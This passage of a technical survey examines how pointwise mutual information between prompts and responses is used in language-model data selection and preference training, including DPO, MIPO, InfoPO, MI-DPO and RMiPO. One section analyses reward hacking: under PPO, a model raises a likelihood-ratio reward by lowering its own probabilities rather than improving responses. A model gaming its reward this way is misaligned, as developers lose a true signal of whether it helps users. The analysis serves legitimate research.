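Methods should also be compared using the same number of training tokens. If the selected responses average 400 tokens and the random ones 200, the selected set has twice as much text for the same number of examples. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), which selects individual tokens within examples, matches the total number of retained tokens across methods as closely as possible and applies the same retention rates to its random baseline. For whole examples, one can add random pairs until the response token counts match. The random set will then contain more prompts, which may be an advantage, so reporting the comparison with equal numbers of examples is also useful.

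Weighting needs its own control, which one can get by shuffling the weights among the examples and training again. The shuffled weights have the same effective sample size and require the same computation, so any difference in results comes from which examples got the high weights. If length is a concern, one can shuffle only among responses of similar length.

A method's settings, including λ and the cutoff, should be chosen on different benchmarks from those used for the final results. Random selection has no settings to tune, so tuning on the test benchmarks gives every other method an advantage over it. This advantage can be large. When Li, Wang and colleagues changed the number of clusters in their selection method, its average on the main benchmarks ranged from 45.23 to 50.85, while random selection scored 46.06. Similarly, someone who tries six strategies should pick the best one on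 one set of benchmarks and report its gain on another.

Finally, the test needs both tasks with open-ended prompts and tasks whose prompts determine or contain the answer, with separate results for each kind. Ivison and colleagues would have found IFD far better than random selection if they had tested only on AlpacaEval, and far worse if they had tested only on SQuAD.

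## Using the ratio on preference pairs and as a reward

The log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair differ by

[log p(chosen|x) − log p(rejected|x)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]

The first bracket is the difference in conditional log-likelihood, and the second is the difference in marginal log-likelihood. Because PMI is symmetric, the result is positive when the prompt is easier to guess from the chosen response than from the rejected one.

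Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't remove errors in the marginal, because those errors depend on the response. If estimating the marginal with an empty prompt understates one response's log marginal by 20 nats and the other's by 5, the difference between their log ratios is off by 15 nats.

### Relevance, truth and harm

The pairwise difference works well when the rejected response is off topic. When both responses are on topic, it can favor the wrong one, as two invented pairs show.

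| Prompt | Response | log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many moons does Mars have? | Chosen: "Two." | −2 | −9 | 7 |
| | Rejected: "Mars has seven moons." | −7 | −22 | 15 |
| How do I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi? | Chosen: "I can't help with that." | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| | Rejected: step-by-step instructions | −60 | −105 | 45 |

"Two." is correct, but it also answers many other questions. Its conditional log-likelihood is 5 nats higher than the false answer's and its marginal log-likelihood is 13 nats higher, so the log-ratio favors the false answer by 8 nats. In the second pair, the refusal's conditional and marginal log-likelihoods are higher by 57 and 100 nats, so the log-ratio favors the harmful instructions by 43. The refusal's log-ratio could never have been much higher, because the refusal suits every harmful prompt equally well. Conditional likelihood ranks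 both pairs correctly here, though partly because the chosen responses are short.

The ratio measures only relevance, while people who label preference pairs also care about truth, safety and style. Instructions for getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi identify their prompt better than a refusal does, so a better estimate of PMI would still favor them. If a developer discarded pairs whose rejected response has the higher log-ratio, on the assumption that someone mixed up the labels, they would lose many of the safety examples they most want to keep.

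### DPO's own ratio

DPO also uses a ratio of likelihoods, but a different one. It starts from the goal of earning a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from the starting model:

maximize (average reward) − β × (divergence of the trained model from the starting model)

The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r / β) and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

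r(x, y) = β log [p_train(y|x) / p_start(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO then assumes that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. This assumption is called the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [p_train(chosen|x) / p_start(chosen|x)] − β log [p_train(rejected|x) / p_start(rejected|x)])

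Each ratio compares an answer's likelihood given the prompt under two models. The models are identical before training, so every ratio is one and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, whatever the answers' PMI. Suppose training raises the log-likelihood of "Two." from −2 to −1.5 and lowers that of the false answer from −7 to −9. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.58, but the false answer may still have the higher PMI.

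Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, give another interpretation of DPO's ratio, as the probability of a response among preferred responses to a prompt divided by its probability among rejected responses to that prompt. If preferred and rejected responses are equally common, the ratio equals the odds that the response is preferred. The conditional-to-marginal ratio, by contrast, doesn't involve preferences.

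An identity connects the two ratios:

log [p_train(y|x) / p_start(y|x)] = (PMI under the trained model − PMI under the starting model) + log [p_train(y) / p_start(y)]

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the last term is close to zero when the two models are similar, so that DPO's ratio would measure the change in PMI. Measurements on Tulu3 by Oyama and colleagues suggest that the term can be large. When they compared a model before and after DPO, it averaged −26.3 nats, while the mean log-ratio rose by only 2.3.

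### Responses to other prompts as rejected examples

Nam and colleagues construct preference pairs in which the chosen response is determined only by relevance to the prompt. Their method, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), needs a list of prompts but no human labels or stronger model. The starting model generates the chosen response from the pair's own prompt and the rejected response from a different, random prompt. It is then trained on these pairs with DPO.

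They also use the method for personalization, where each prompt comes with a description of the user. "Explain random variables" might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a seventh-grader. The model generates the rejected response from the same prompt with another user's description or none.

This rewards PMI because DPO learns to tell a response drawn from p_start(y|x) from one drawn from p_start(y). As with PMIScore, the best possible score for this task is the PMI, here under the starting model. InfoNCE, the loss that trains a scorer for this task, has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss when there is one rejected response. DPO minimizes this loss with its own ratio as the score, so at the optimum its implicit reward equals the PMI, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

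Substituting PMI for the reward in DPO's solution shows which responses the fully optimized model would favor. It would rank them by

log p_start(y|x) − λ log p_start(y), with λ = 1 / (1 + β)

This is the score from maximum mutual information decoding. Nam and colleagues used β = 0.1, so λ is 0.91, which is close to full subtraction. In the earlier example about age, the garbled reply would score 3.6 and "Twenty-five" would score 2.8. For the Wi-Fi question, the instructions would score 35 and the refusal 1.5. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and all the training text comes from a fluent model, so garbled replies are unlikely. The effect on refusals is a more realistic concern, and none of the paper's seven test sets is designed to measure it.

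The personalization tests used five small models and three sets of prompts. Two, Community Alignment and PRISM, come from real users, whose preferences GPT-4o inferred from the responses they had chosen. The third, Multifaceted Bench, has synthetic preferences. The table gives win rates on Community Alignment, including ties, against the responses the users chose. A larger model from the same family judged the comparisons. "Prompting" means that the untrained model was given the user's description.

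| Model | Prompting | SFT on the chosen responses | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.00 | 83.83 | 93.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.00 | 84.17 | 90.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.50 | 60.50 | 78.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76.00 | 74.33 | 80.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.50 | 77.00 | 81.50 |

The gain shrinks as models grow but doesn't vanish. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with MIPO won 54 to 62 percent of comparisons with prompting, according to four judges from OpenAI and Google. Some of the gain may be due to length, since in three of the four published examples the MIPO response is at least twice as long as the untrained model's.

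More surprisingly, the method also improved accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The table gives averages over GSM8K, SVAMP (another set of school mathematics problems) and the two ARC tests.

| Model | Before training | SFT on the model's own responses | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.72 | 35.48 | 45.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.67 | 71.33 | 76.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.61 | 66.89 | 75.22 |
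| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.64 | 85.44 | 87.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.71 | 91.48 | 92.22 |

Many of the chosen solutions must have been wrong, since the models wrote them without help, and SFT on those solutions made every model worse. The improvement must therefore come from the contrast with responses to other problems, perhaps because this contrast teaches the model to attend to the details of the given problem.

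### How the choice of rejected responses affects MIPO

Nam and colleagues compared several sources of rejected responses. One source, reshuffling, pairs each chosen response with a prompt it wasn't written for, which avoids generating new responses. The results below are for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Rejected response | Community Alignment | PRISM | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 63.50 | 39.18 | 39.29 |
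| Reshuffled chosen responses | 71.83 | 50.86 | 40.87 |
| Same prompt, random user | 68.00 | 60.31 | 55.95 |
| Same prompt, no user description | 78.83 | 59.79 | 74.60 |
| Random letters and digits | – | – | 34.5 |

Random strings differ from the chosen responses more than any other rejected responses in the table, yet training on them left the model slightly worse than prompting. This may be because, as *Instruction Quality Matters* points out in its analysis of DPO, a model soon learns to separate a good response from a trivially bad one, and the pair then has almost no further effect on training. A response that answers the question but ignores the user is harder to reject, so the model has to learn how the user's description should change the answer.

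Responses written without a description also match the theory most closely, since they approximate the average over all users. They may also have an advantage unrelated to PMI. If descriptions lead the model to write longer responses, the chosen responses will be longer than the rejected ones, and DPO will also teach the model to write longer responses. Reshuffling avoids this because the same responses appear as both chosen and rejected.

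MIPO's personalization results are the best across these sources of rejected responses, while each competing method had only one version. For the four smaller models, this advantage is small, since always leaving out the user's description would have lowered the reported figures by at most 1.8 points. According to their caption, the mathematics and multiple-choice results also use the best source, but for the same four models the figures come from reshuffling, which was sometimes the worse choice. SFT and MIPO therefore trained on the same responses in those tests.

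Using more rejected responses per chosen one generally helped on Multifaceted Bench. Qwen2.5 3B's score rose from 70.6 with one rejected response to 81.0 with five, then fell to 78.6 with ten. The test has only 84 prompts, so the drop is a difference of two prompts.

### Rewarding the ratio under the model being trained

Nam and colleagues also used the ratio directly as a reward. The model wrote responses, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained it to increase

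log p_train(y|x, user) − log p_train(y|x)

This did worse than MIPO in all 15 combinations of model and test set, and worse than prompting alone in seven of them. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on Community Alignment, the win rate was 39.67, compared with 63.5 for prompting and 78.83 for MIPO.

Their explanation is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model being trained supplies both probabilities, so it can raise the reward by lowering the response's probability without the user's description. Suppose a response has a log-likelihood of −50 with the description and −60 without it, which gives a reward of 10. If training lowers the −60 to −80, the reward rises to 30, although the user receives the same response. This can't happen in MIPO because its reward comes from a frozen model.

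The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed other things besides the model that computes the ratio. PPO trains on new responses as the model writes them, while DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. The PPO settings that the paper lists for its other rewards also include a very weak penalty (coefficient 0.001) for moving away from the starting model. DPO's β, which has the same role, was 0.1, but the PPO rewards were rescaled, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

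SAMI, another of the paper's baselines, gives a further reason for doubt. It is an earlier method for teaching a model to follow written principles, and it also computes its ratio under the model being trained. It still did almost as well as MIPO, with a higher win rate in three of the 15 combinations, the same in four and a lower one in eight. SAMI trains on fixed responses, and it includes the true description in the average in its denominator, which caps the ratio. Either feature might prevent reward hacking. Running PPO with the ratio computed under the frozen starting model would be a cleaner test.

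The ratio under the trained model also worked well when added to another reward. When Nam and colleagues added it to a rating from a language model judge, Qwen2.5 7B reached 86.0 on Community Alignment, against 80.5 with the rating alone and 81.5 with MIPO. The combination also beat MIPO on the other two test sets, though each result for this model comes from a single run. The judge was a copy of the model before training, so smaller models had less reliable judges, and the combination never beat MIPO for them. The 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models have identical results on Community Alignment, both for the ratio alone (72.67 ± 6.05) and for the ratio with the rating (74.50 ± 8.67). This is probably a copying error, so these figures need checking.

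### Mutual information between which variables?

Other methods bring mutual information into preference training in quite different ways.

| Method | Variables that the information relates | Model | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPO | Prompt (or user description) and response | Starting model | Reward |
| InfoPO | Response and preference label, given the prompt | Trained model, relative to the starting model | Quantity to maximize |
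| MI-DPO | Prompt and response | Trained model | Cost |
| RMiPO | Prompt and response | Trained model | Sets how hard to train on each pair |

*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) maximizes the mutual information between a response and its label, which is 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected. It treats the prompt as known, so a response gets no credit just for being relevant to it. The Wi-Fi instructions have a high PMI because much of their prompt can be inferred from them. Their label of 0 can also be inferred from them, and InfoPO uses this to make them less likely.

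Xiao and colleagues show that estimating this information with InfoNCE gives exactly the DPO loss. They then substitute another estimator, called NWJ, which leads to a different loss:

loss = −log p_train(chosen|x) + p_train(rejected|x) / p_start(rejected|x)

DPO's loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster. In InfoPO's loss, the first term always pushes the chosen response's probability up, and the downward push on the rejected response weakens as its probability falls. Once the rejected response's probability is 1 percent of its starting value, the downward push is 1 percent as strong as it was at the start.

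With Llama 3 8B, InfoPO scored 49.13 on GSM8K, compared with 38.67 for DPO. CPO, a method that adds a likelihood term for the chosen response to a preference loss, scored 46.93, so that term probably explains most of the gain in mathematics. The term doesn't explain the results on AlpacaEval 2, where InfoPO scored 26.6, DPO 15.5 and CPO 8.1.

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) relates the same variables as InfoPO. *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF* derives DPO from another estimator, the one behind MINE. The claim that DPO maximizes mutual information therefore means little unless we specify the variables, and it doesn't support weighting pairs by PMI.

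Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, return to prompts and responses but treat the information between them as a cost. Their model should depend on the prompt only as far as the reward justifies it. In the loss, which they call MI-DPO, a prior ζ(y) takes the place of the starting model. This is a distribution over responses that ignores the prompt, and the best choice for it is the trained model's true marginal. With that choice, DPO's ratio becomes the ratio of conditional to marginal likelihood:

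loss = −log σ(α log [p_train(chosen|x) / ζ(chosen)] − α log [p_train(rejected|x) / ζ(rejected)])

This loss raises the chosen response's ratio even though information is penalized. Under that penalty, an optimal model depends on the prompt only where the reward is high, so a high ratio is evidence of a high reward. An untrained model has not been optimized this way, so its high ratios are evidence only of relevance. Starting from such a model, the loss trains hardest on the pairs where relevance and preference disagree. With α = 0.1, the gradient weight is 0.69 for the Mars pair and 0.99 for the Wi-Fi pair, compared with 0.5 for every pair at the start of DPO.

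Tutunov and colleagues recover DPO and seven of its variants by choosing different priors. All eight priors depend on the prompt, but the connection to mutual information requires a prior that doesn't, so the unification is mostly algebraic. They also suggest learning the prior together with the model, because this can only lower the loss. But an unrestricted prior could bring the loss close to zero by giving rejected responses a high probability, without improving the model. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear whether the true marginal would work better than the starting model in practice.

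Liao and colleagues let the labels decide which response to favor and use the log-ratio only to adjust the training. Their method, RMiPO, builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the starting model and uses log-likelihood per token as the reward. SimPO requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin. RMiPO calculates a margin for each pair:

margin = min + (max − min) × exp(−max(0, D))

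Here D is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. When D is zero or negative, the margin stays at its maximum and the pair gets more weight in training. If the margin can range from 0 to 2 and the two responses have equal rewards, the pair's gradient weight is 0.88 when D is negative and close to 0.5 when D is large. Both invented pairs above would get the maximum margin, so the refusal that a filter might discard would get more weight.

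RMiPO uses PMI partly because it discounts stock phrases. On Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, the differences in conditional likelihood also clustered near zero and were a weak guide to which response people preferred. RMiPO outperformed the methods it was compared with and reduced training overhead by more than 15 percent.

However, the formula is sensitive to length because D is a difference between sums over tokens. At D = 5, the margin is already within 1 percent of its minimum, and D can reach tens of nats for pairs of long responses. For such pairs, the margin depends almost entirely on the sign of D, which an error in the marginal can flip.

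### Splitting a reward into two parts

A reward model, which many developers train on preference pairs to grade responses, can also neglect the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a strong public reward model by replacing the prompts in its training data with randomly chosen ones. The difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses stayed centered on its original value. Most training pairs contain different responses, so a model can learn to tell the chosen from the rejected without using the prompt.

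They split the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the responses, and a prompt-related part. To find the prompt-free part, they consider the prompts that could have produced both responses. They then search for the number that, when subtracted from the reward gap for each prompt, makes the average preference exactly one half.

For example, suppose three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 2.5 and 2. The prompt-free part is 2.5, so only 0.5 of the gap for the first prompt depends on the prompt. If the gaps were 3, 0 and −3, the prompt-free part would be zero, and the first prompt's whole gap of 3 would depend on the prompt.

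Subtracting the prompt-free part resembles subtracting log p(y), since both remove what the response contributes by itself. But Mao and colleagues subtract from a reward, which can reflect truth and safety as well as relevance. Their calculation has the same weakness as the averaged-prompt marginal: it weights each prompt by the likelihood of both responses after it, so one prompt can easily dominate. If that is the pair's own prompt, nearly the whole reward gap will appear to be prompt-free. Mao and colleagues allow approximate likelihoods, which may reduce the problem.

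During training, the method updates the reward model on the pairs with small prompt-free gaps and returns the others to the pool for later. This improved the reward model and the language models trained with it. The method treats a large prompt-free gap as a sign of bias, such as a preference for long responses, but a gap can also be large because one response is wrong whatever the prompt. For example, "Mars has seven moons" is always false, so a reward model should always mark it down. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the prompt, so this method may suit safety data better than data about facts.

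### Prompt quality and IFD as a control

*Instruction Quality Matters* improves the prompts before building preference pairs, while all of the methods above take the prompts as given. The model being trained writes two responses to each of 32,000 prompts, and a reward model scores them. If the worse response scores below a threshold, GPT-4o criticizes the prompt on points such as clarity and completeness, then rewrites it. The model responds again, and the process repeats up to three times.

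Refining the prompts raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.90 to 18.78 for Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, and from 12.95 to 14.60 for Mistral 7B. Three methods of filtering the examples instead gave Llama win rates between 8.63 and 10.09, all below the result for the full original data.

The refined prompts might have helped only because they were easier. The study treats the small rise in IFD reported earlier as evidence that they were not. This is a weak control, since a task can become easier without any change in IFD. The model also wrote new responses to the refined prompts, and if those were longer, their length alone could have raised IFD. Scoring the same responses with the original and refined prompts would remove the effect of length, and asking people to rate the difficulty of both versions would test the claim directly. The study did ask people whether the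 refined prompts kept their original purpose, and they judged that 88.4 percent of the prompts did.
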